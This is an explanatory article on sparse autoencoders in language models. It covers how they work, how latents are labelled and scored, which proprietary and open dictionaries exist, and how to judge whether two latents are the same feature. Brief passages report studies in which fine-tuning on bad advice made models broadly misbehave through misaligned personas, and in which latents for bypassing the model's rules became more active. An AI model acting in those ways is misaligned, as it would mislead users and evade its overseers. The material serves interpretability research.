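# Do the same sparse-autoencoder features appear in proprietary and open language models?

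## How a sparse autoencoder turns a model's activations into a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a much larger one, usually a language model. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that are hard to interpret directly. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a fixed set of thousands or millions, called its dictionary. Many of these components correspond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or mistakes in computer code.

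Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, have trained SAEs on proprietary models whose weights (the numbers set in training) they keep secret. Google DeepMind and other groups have published whole dictionaries for open models, which anyone can download. Someone who finds a component for deception in an open model would like to know whether the proprietary models have it too. Outsiders can't compare the two dictionaries directly, because they can't access most of the proprietary one. What "the same component" could mean also depends on what a component is and how it got its name.

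### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Each of the model's layers computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one depth is an activation vector, and most SAEs work on these vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used activation vectors from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used vectors from a layer five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4.

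Interpreting a model from its single neurons, the units inside its layers, mostly fails because a typical neuron is active on several unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE components by hand and found the neurons much harder to interpret. For 82% of the components they tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the component above 0.3, so most of these components did not simply duplicate a neuron.

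The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in tiny networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When features are rare, such networks store more of them than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap. A readout along one direction then picks up a little of the others, but this interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together.

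Interference also explains why an SAE needs a nonlinear step. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two rare features share a single dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained, whereas a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. They add that features at right angles also produce muddled neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the two may not line up because the architecture fixes the coordinate axes while training fixes the feature directions. A muddled neuron is therefore not proof of superposition, but the thing to look for is a direction in either case.

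### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each component, which gives far more numbers than x has. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all of them to zero. The decoder rebuilds x from the few that remain:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x̂ ("x-hat") is the rebuilt activation, and b is a baseline vector that is the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation value of component i on this input, and it is either zero or positive. The vector dᵢ is that component's decoder direction and has as many entries as x. Σᵢ means "add up over all components". After training, the directions stay fixed and only the values fᵢ(x) change from token to token.

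The literature has no settled word for component i. Gao and colleagues call it a latent. Templeton and colleagues call it a feature, but they also use "feature" for the concept that a direction inside the model represents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) explains in a footnote that its "features" are the SAE's units. From here on, a latent is one learned unit of a dictionary, with its own activation value and decoder direction. A feature is the property of the model's representations that researchers take one or more latents to capture. Latents and features need not match one to one; for instance, several latents can each capture part of the same feature.

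In the simplest design the encoder computes fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ), where wᵢ is a learned vector, cᵢ a learned offset, and ReLU the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training leaves the language model untouched. Researchers run it over a large body of text, collect the activation vectors, and adjust b, wᵢ, cᵢ and dᵢ to lower a loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more latents are active, and λ sets its weight. The SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find.

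SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 penalty, where S is the sum of the activation values, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. Without the multiplication, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match. The penalty depends on how large the values are as well as how many are nonzero, so it pulls all of them towards zero. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe it significantly harms their SAEs.

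Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty, leaving reconstruction error as the whole loss. Their TopK rule keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each token and zeroes the rest. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed JumpReLU, which gives every latent its own threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged. Here S is the number of active latents (the L0 penalty), which can vary from token to token. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually has no effect on a given input and so provides no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient from inputs whose encoder outputs fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

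On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK autoencoders at equal sparsity, and randomly chosen latents of both types were about equally interpretable. Still, the Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries use different sparsity rules and come from layers at different relative depths, so differences between their features could come from those choices rather than from the models.

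### A worked example

Suppose a made-up model has activation vectors with three entries, and the dictionary has five latents. Let the activation vector be x = (2, 2, 1) and the bias be b = (0.4, 0.7, 0), so that x − b = (1.6, 1.3, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the encoder here subtracts b first and uses the decoder directions, all of length 1, as its weights. The encoder output for latent i is then the dot product of its decoder direction dᵢ with x − b, which is the sum of the products of matching entries.

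| Latent | Direction dᵢ | Encoder output | Value under TopK, k = 2 | Value under L1, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | −0.44 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps latents 1 and 3, and the decoder computes

x̂ = (0.4, 0.7, 0) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.6, 2.3, 1)

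The difference x − x̂ is (0.4, −0.3, 0), so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.6 on every latent gives the same result. Turning latent 2 back on at 0.5 would reduce the error to zero but use three latents instead of two. With an L0 penalty of 0.3 per active latent, the loss is lower with two latents (0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85) than with three (0 + 0.9 = 0.9).

The L1 column shows shrinkage. The loss is lowest when 0.5 is subtracted from every encoder output, which switches off latent 2 but also reduces latents 1 and 3. Compared with keeping latents 1 and 3 at full size, this triples the squared error to 0.75 but lowers the total loss from 3.25 to 2.75.

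### Explained variance and dead latents

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in a model's activations a dictionary accounts for. It is 1 minus the ratio of the dictionary's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation, with both errors taken over a large sample of text. If b is the average in the example, the score on that one token is 1 − 0.25/5.25, or about 95%. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65% for their three SAEs, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Their dictionaries therefore leave up to 35% of the variance in that layer of Claude 3 Sonnet unexplained.

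It is hard to say how much such a gap matters. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, and measured how well the altered model predicted text. On a common scale where 0% means removing the activations, the SAE scored 98.2%, but the altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also warn against pursuing reconstruction for its own sake, because a dictionary with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one latent at a time without revealing any structure.

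Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. Anthropic's team and Gao's team both count a latent as dead if it stays at zero over 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in Anthropic's 1-million-latent SAE, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE, compared with up to 90% in runs without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. A dictionary's nominal size can therefore overstate how many latents are available to match with another model's.

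### How a latent gets its label

Training yields numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers run the language model over a large sample of text, record where the latent is active, and read those passages. A person can do this for at most a few hundred latents. The typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144, according to *DECODE* (2026), so a second language model usually writes the labels. Paulo and colleagues showed their labeling model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, with the active tokens marked, at a cost of about $200 per million latents. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), Marcílio-Jr and Eler used the 16 passages that most strongly activated each latent of an open SmolLM2 dictionary and got labels such as "references to keyboard keys and shortcut notations".

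A label depends on the passages used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the passages with the strongest activations are concise and specific but miss the weaker cases, while labels written from the whole range can be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a label covering every use of "stop" still scores well.

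There are several ways to score a label. In simulation, a language model predicts the latent's activation on each token from the label alone, and the score is the correlation with the true values, where 0 is chance. In detection, the model judges whether a passage activates the latent at all. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Chance is usually 0.5 for both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. SAE latents scored well above neurons on the same kinds of test.

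More recent work suggests these scores are less reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same latents on two open models while varying the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the label-writing model and the wording. These choices changed the scores more than the type of SAE did. Under simulation and detection, the ten best-scoring latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good label score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

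Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a flaw in the test items. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries and labels, cuts its passages so that the latent's peak usually falls on the middle token. For 500 random latents of a GPT-2 small dictionary, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979 on fuzzing, while language models that had read the labels scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from code. Under a more cautious assumption about their positions, the rule scores 0.880. Only a few items could show whether the language models used the cue, and these suggest that they rarely did. The labels do carry information. On passages without the cue, one scorer reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

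Another weakness of all these scores is that they give more information about the text where a latent is active than about the text where it should be active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate passages from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (clean match), and for the four latents they studied closely, the strongest activations matched the label well. They had much more trouble measuring whether a latent is reliably active wherever its concept appears.

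### Steering

A latent's label describes what occurs alongside its activity. To test what the latent does, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation vector, or subtracting it, and letting the rest of the model run. In the worked example, raising latent 4 from 0 to 3 adds (−1.8, 0, 2.4) to x.

Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A latent active on code errors was more informative because raising and lowering it both had effects that fit its label. When they raised it on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have had without the bug. They had written the label from passages alone, so these effects are independent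 evidence for it.

However, a latent's label doesn't always match its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it share no simple pattern. Its detection score is 0.6, barely above chance. Across their sample, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects. They also compare interventions only at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention in any direction makes a model repeat itself regardless of the prompt, and repetitive output is easy to describe.

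## Which dictionaries exist and what their makers have published

Repeating a steering experiment requires the model's weights and the latent's decoder direction. Both are available to outsiders for a growing number of open models, but neither is available for Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For those three, Anthropic and OpenAI have published only some specifications, example texts for some latents, and accounts of their experiments.

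### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied the fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic released in March 2024, not the base model. They trained three SAEs, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, on the released model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. Many latents are dead, which leaves about 2.7 million live ones in the 4-million dictionary and about 12 million in the 34-million dictionary. The training data was text only, yet some latents also activate on images of the things they respond to in text.

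Because Anthropic treats the model as proprietary for safety and competitive reasons, the published work omits the model's size, leaves the units off some plots and uses a simplified tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). For each latent they discuss, Templeton and colleagues print passages from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly and link to a larger random sample. The random sample is more useful for judging a label. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, but it also activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Each latent has a fixed identifier, such as 34M/31164353 for the bridge, so researchers elsewhere can at least refer to the same latent.

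### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activity. They chose a late layer because they expected it to contain many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token. In describing the set-up, they don't say whether they used the base or the chat version. They lacked the compute to train this SAE to convergence, the point where more training stops helping. Even so, it has about 15 million live latents, more than the Claude dictionary that has twice as many latents in total.

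Alongside its announcement *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI released training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small (a much older open model) and a public viewer. The viewer also covers the GPT-4 SAE and shows documents in which a given latent is active. One GPT-4 latent, for example, is active on phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. OpenAI did not release the GPT-4 SAE's weights, so visitors can read the examples but can't run new text through the SAE. Many of the latents would also be poor candidates for matching with features in other models. OpenAI warns that some have no clear pattern and that others are sometimes active on text unrelated to their usual concept.

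The GPT-4o dictionary has 2.1 million latents and comes from the model's middle layer. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained it on a subset of GPT-4o's pre-training data because they expected the representations that matter for generalization to form during pre-training. They then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on correct or incorrect advice.

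Wang and colleagues were looking for latents that explain why narrow fine-tuning made the model behave badly in general. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest control over the bad behaviour, several of which concern misaligned personas. Because they chose the ten for this one purpose, and the ten are only one in every 210,000 latents, a concept missing from them may still be elsewhere in the dictionary. The example passages behind the ten descriptions come from openly available web and chat datasets, so outsiders can run them through an open model.

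### The open releases

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a set of dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 2 models. They cover every layer of the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B) and three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 if each sparsity level counts separately. Few groups have the resources for this, since the project used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. At one middle layer in each of the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs of seven widths, from about 16,000 latents to about a million, so researchers can isolate the effect of width. All the dictionaries are for base models except a small set for three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

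McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did the same for five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and trained a chat-model counterpart for every base-model dictionary. They made each chat dictionary by training the finished base dictionary further on conversations, using prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma models. This took less compute than starting again, and it makes the two dictionaries easy to compare latent by latent. But some of their resemblance comes from the shared starting point, so a latent that appears in both is weaker evidence of recurrence than a match between two independently trained SAEs.

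The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University released Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the dictionaries cover every layer, use a TopK rule and were trained on the public SlimPajama text collection.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of which are base models. The team trained the SAEs on in-house pre-training text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* is partly a response to these choices. Its SAEs are for the chat versions of Qwen3, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use, and were trained on the public FineWeb-Edu dataset so that others can reproduce the work.

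Two smaller releases matter because they cover chat models. In 2025, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen trained SAEs for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B while looking for persona latents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, made an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has twice as many parameters as the largest model in the Qwen release.

Most people will find these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, the website whose stored passages Chen examined. Johnny Lin created the site, which now lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors. Each latent's page shows the passages that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes most and how often it is active. Users can also search labels by meaning, enter their own text to see which latents respond, and steer models in the browser or through an API. Some latents have no label. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment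 with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used the site's labels where they could and had a language model write the rest.

Neuronpedia hosts several releases by Anthropic researchers, but it lists no Claude models and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o. It does list some open OpenAI models, including GPT-2 small and gpt-oss-20b, and hosts dictionaries for both. Outsiders can therefore inspect the latents of some OpenAI models, but not of those in which OpenAI reported its most striking findings.

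### The dictionaries side by side

| Model | Base or chat | Layers | Latents | Sparsity rule | What outsiders can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Chat | Middle | 1M, 4M, 34M | L1 penalty, under 300 active on average | Example texts and labels for selected latents |
| GPT-4 | Unspecified | One, 5/6 of the way through | 16M | TopK | Example texts in a viewer, training code |
| GPT-4o | Pre-training text, then applied to chat model | Middle | 2.1M | – | Descriptions of selected latents |
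| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Base | All | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | SAE weights, Neuronpedia |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 9, 20 and 31 of 42 | 16K, 131K | JumpReLU | SAE weights, Neuronpedia |
| Gemma 2 27B | Base | 10, 22 and 34 of 46 | 131K | JumpReLU | SAE weights, Neuronpedia |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Both | All | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU, targets of 10 to 150 active | SAE weights, Neuronpedia |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope) | Base | All | – | TopK | SAE weights, Neuronpedia |
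| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | All | 32K to 128K | TopK, 50 or 100 active | SAE weights, Neuronpedia |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (Arditi and Chen) | Chat | Several | 131K | 64 active | SAE weights, Neuronpedia |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Goodfire) | Chat | – | – | – | Neuronpedia |

The widest Gemma dictionaries exist only for a few layers. In Gemma 3, these layers are about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

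### Why a direct comparison is unsafe

On paper, the closest open counterpart to Anthropic's 1-million-latent dictionary is the 1-million-latent dictionary for the middle layer of the Gemma 3 27B chat model. Both come from the middle of a fine-tuned model and have the same nominal width. If a search of the Gemma dictionary finds nothing similar to a particular Claude latent, the models may really differ, but several other differences between the two setups could also explain the result. Most other pairs in the table have more of these differences.

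Depth is the easiest difference to see. The Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o dictionaries come from the middle of their models, and the GPT-4 dictionary comes from much later. Vetter and colleagues compared layers within four open chat models, looking for latents whose activity changed after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The latents they found in early layers were mostly about the structure of the prompt, and those in late layers were mostly about the structure of the output. Latents with clear meanings, such as sarcasm or manipulation, stood out best in the layers between. Someone who compared GPT-4's late layer with Claude's middle layer could therefore mistake an effect of depth for a difference between companies. The Gemma 3 dictionaries at 85% depth are a better match for the GPT-4 dictionary. Even equal relative depth is only a rough guide. In Llama 3.1 8B, the clearest layer that Vetter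 and colleagues examined was layer 11 of 32, about a third of the way through, although they examined no layer in the second half of that model.

Templeton and colleagues found that the less often a concept occurs, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a latent for it. A rare concept can therefore be missing from a 32,000-latent Qwen dictionary and present in a 34-million-latent Claude one, even if both models represent it equally well. A larger dictionary may also divide one broad latent into several narrow ones, an effect called feature splitting, so that the broad latent has no single counterpart in the larger dictionary.

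Dictionaries with the same number of latents can still differ in how fine-grained they are. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active latents, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. A million latents could therefore be a fine-grained dictionary for Gemma 3 27B and a coarse one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's size, so outsiders can't correct for the difference.

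The sparsity settings also differ. Some Gemma 3 dictionaries target 10 active latents per token, while Anthropic reports only that Claude's dictionaries average fewer than 300. If Claude's average is well above 10, its dictionaries can use more latents on each token, including weak ones. A latent that is active on a passage in one dictionary may therefore be inactive in the other because stronger latents have used up the limit.

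Reconstruction scores are even harder to compare, because the makers treat extreme activations differently. Some tokens, often the first in a text, have activation vectors far larger than the rest. Explained variance uses squared errors, so a few of these tokens can dominate the score. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out the special tokens marking the start and end of a text. The Qwen Team discards extremely large activations, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the release doesn't specify the exact cutoff. A gap of a few points in explained variance between two releases may therefore reflect which tokens their makers counted.

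An SAE learns latents only for what occurs in its training text, and these dictionaries were trained on web collections, private pre-training mixes and chat logs. Passage length also limits what can occur. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, roughly two or three sentences, and acknowledge that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. Deception that unfolds over a long conversation, for example, would rarely appear in full in such a passage. The training text also affects the labels. Two groups could give the same feature different names because one corpus contained villains in novels and the other contained chat users asking for villains.

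Activation values on shared text are hard to compare when models tokenize the text differently. "Golden Gate Bridge" might be three tokens in one model and five in another, so the values don't match one to one. Researchers can compare whole words or passages instead, but with less precision. Claude 3 Sonnet's published highlights use a simplified tokenizer, so they may not show exactly which of the model's tokens activated the latent.

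The choice between a base and a chat model probably matters little for most latents but a good deal for some. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier Google DeepMind work in which most base-model latents remained usable after chat training. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge has no obvious reason to change when a model learns to hold conversations, but latents for the assistant's own character are more likely to change. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on harmful advice, latents for refusal and assistant identity became less active, and latents for attempts to bypass the model's rules became more active. These are among the kinds of latents that people most want to compare across companies. If such a latent is missing from the open dictionaries for base models, which include Llama Scope and most of Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope, that is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

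## What it means for two models to have the same feature

Suppose an open model and a proprietary model each have a latent labeled "flattery". Calling them the same feature could mean that they have the same decoder direction, that they activate on the same text, that they have the same effect on the model's output, or only that people describe them in the same words. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) give formulas for direction, activation and effect, and prove that two latents can agree perfectly by one of these criteria and not at all by another.

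### Direction, activation, effect and label

Take a latent j from one dictionary and a latent k from another, where both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model. With every decoder direction scaled to length 1,

direction similarity = dⱼ · dₖ

Most papers call this dot product cosine similarity. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Co-activation similarity measures how closely the two latents' activation values agree over a body of text:

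co-activation similarity = E[fⱼ fₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²])

Here E means the average over all tokens in the text. Activation values are never negative, so the similarity lies between 0, when the latents are never active on the same token, and 1, when their values are always proportional. If latent j has the values 2, 1, 0, 0 on four tokens and latent k has 1, 2, 0, 0, the three averages are 1, 1.25 and 1.25, and the similarity is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Doubling all of one latent's values doesn't change the similarity, which is useful because activations differ in size between models.

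Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when a researcher removes each latent's contribution. Let F be the rest of the model, from this layer to the output, which is usually a score for every possible next token. Removing latent j changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = F(x − fⱼ(x) dⱼ) − F(x)

and two such changes have

causal similarity = E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E[‖eⱼ‖²] E[‖eₖ‖²])

The score runs from −1 for opposite effects to 1 for effects that are always in the same direction and proportional in size. Removing a latent does nothing on tokens where it is inactive, so the score depends on both when a latent is active and what it does.

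To compare labels, a person or a language model reads two descriptions and judges whether they mean the same thing. Outsiders often have only this method, because it requires no access to either model. For example, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, written by an outside reader, tallies the safety-relevant latents that Anthropic listed for its 1-million-latent dictionary to see whether they recur in the 34-million-latent one. Anthropic's researchers could have compared the directions, since both dictionaries come from the same layer. Two latents labeled "flattery" might be active on different text, such as insincere praise in one dictionary and any compliment in the other.

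### Where the criteria disagree

Two latents can have a direction similarity of 1 and a co-activation similarity of 0, or the reverse, even if the dictionary reconstructs every activation vector perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two small constructions. In the first, all activation vectors lie along a single direction and differ only in length. One latent is active when the length is at most 2, and another with the same direction is active when it is more than 2, so the two are never active together. A real model might have something like this for mild and extravagant flattery. In the second, every activation vector contains equal amounts of two perpendicular directions, and each direction has its own latent, so the two latents always have the same value.

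An SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights, so *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats a latent as a pair of encoder weights and a decoder direction. Earlier work usually identified a latent with its decoder direction alone.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used a toy model with known features to measure how often a latent matches a feature's direction but is never active when the feature is present. Counting a cosine of at least 0.9 as a match, this happened for 2 of 22 features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a badly trained one. Some of these silent latents had cosines of almost exactly 1. The mismatches arose partly because Bal followed common practice and ignored the cosine's sign, so a latent pointing the opposite way counted as a match. Toy models often store two features in opposite directions along one dimension, so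 a latent for one can count as a match for the other. In the badly trained SAE, some latents were also repeatedly excluded by the TopK step. The evidence from a real model is limited, because only 7 of 83 concepts had a match in direction in a GPT-2 small dictionary. One of those seven matches was silent.

Activation and effect are more closely linked. If removing a latent changes the activation vector only slightly, the output changes by about −fⱼ(x) J dⱼ, where J is the matrix of F's derivatives: how much each output score moves when each entry of x moves. If J is also the same for every input, the formula for causal similarity splits into two factors:

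causal similarity ≈ co-activation similarity × cos(J dⱼ, J dₖ)

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so under these assumptions the magnitude of the causal similarity can't exceed the co-activation similarity. For example, two latents with a co-activation similarity of 0.5 have a causal similarity of at most 0.5, even if their directions have the same effect on the output.

In a real language model, J varies from input to input. Suvorikova and colleagues show that a similar limit then applies, but it uses a version of co-activation similarity that gives more weight to tokens where the output responds strongly to the two latents. Because removing a strongly active latent is not a small change, they also add an error term for that case, which depends on how sharply F curves along the way. Measured causal similarity can therefore slightly exceed ordinary co-activation similarity.

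Two latents can have similar directions but opposite effects on a model's output. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1, and suppose the latents have directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, rescaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, which almost any study would count as a match. But if only the v component affects the later layers, the two latents push the output in opposite directions.

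A steering experiment tests only the cosine factor of the two-factor formula, because the researcher chooses when to add the direction. Two latents can steer a model in the same way and still have a causal similarity of 0 if they are never active on the same text.

### Two models have two spaces

Suvorikova and colleagues compare only dictionaries of a single model. With two models, the dot product of two decoder directions is meaningless because the directions belong to different spaces. The vectors may not even have the same number of entries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied two embedding models (models that turn a whole text into one vector) whose vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 entries. Even if the numbers matched, the directions wouldn't be directly comparable, because an engineer could rotate every activation vector in a model and undo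 the rotation wherever a later layer reads it. This would change every decoder direction without changing the model's output. Researchers therefore have to estimate a map from one space to the other, such as a rotation, before comparing directions.

Comparing two layers of the same model raises a milder version of this problem. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that matching by decoder direction works well only for neighbouring layers, because dictionaries from more distant layers reconstruct very different vectors. They describe each latent by the tokens on which it is most active, weighted by activation value, and represent those tokens by their vectors in one reference layer. Two latents count as close if their tokens have similar vectors there, even if the tokens are different.

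Co-activation similarity is easier to measure across two models than causal similarity. Anyone with both models and both dictionaries can run the same text through them and compare activation values by word or passage. Causal similarity also requires comparable outputs. If the models use different tokens, researchers can't compare next-token scores directly and must use a coarser measure, such as how often each model flatters the user after steering. Suvorikova and colleagues prove the limit on causal similarity only for one model, but the same algebra would extend it to two models if their outputs were in a common form.

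### Splitting and absorption

When feature splitting divides a broad latent, the narrower latents are often easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". To detect splits, they train a classifier that may use only a few latents, then allow it one more. They count a split if the classifier's F1 score rises by more than 0.03. F1 combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same procedure.

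Feature absorption is harder to notice. A specific latent activates instead of a general one on cases the general one should cover. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly. When they removed this component, the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

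Training an SAE for sparsity encourages feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive where a more specific one is active. "Short" always starts with "S", so an SAE can represent the word with one latent instead of two by including "starts with S" in the latent for "short". If the two features have orthogonal directions and a value of 1 each, the L1 penalty is 2 for separate latents and √2, or about 1.41, for a merged latent that gives the same reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this cause in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, the general latent did not activate on inputs where the specific one did. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

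Chanin and colleagues see feature absorption as a problem for anyone who wants a latent to track bias or deceptive behaviour reliably. A latent for deception could fail to activate on, say, insurance fraud because a more specific latent has absorbed those cases. If this hasn't happened in the other model's dictionary, only that model's deception latent will activate on insurance fraud, even if both models represent deception in the same way.

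Peng and colleagues have evidence that feature splitting may partly reverse as dictionaries grow. In a 512-latent dictionary for a Google embedding model, one latent was active on at least 88% of the inputs in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a 2,048-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent was active on only 24% of the "ab" inputs, and a separate latent was active on 87% of them. At much larger sizes, a latent for the letter "a" in general returned. The dip in coverage disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per input as the largest ones. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from sparsity limits that are too tight, though they tested embedding models, not chat models.

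### Why a feature family needs a many-to-many match

Suppose a latent fⱼ in one dictionary corresponds to several latents in another, each of which has the same activation value as fⱼ on its own portion of the text and is inactive elsewhere. If one of these latents, fₖ, accounts for a share m of fⱼ's mean squared activation, then E[fⱼ fₖ] and E[fₖ²] both equal m × E[fⱼ²], so the co-activation similarity of fⱼ and fₖ is √m.

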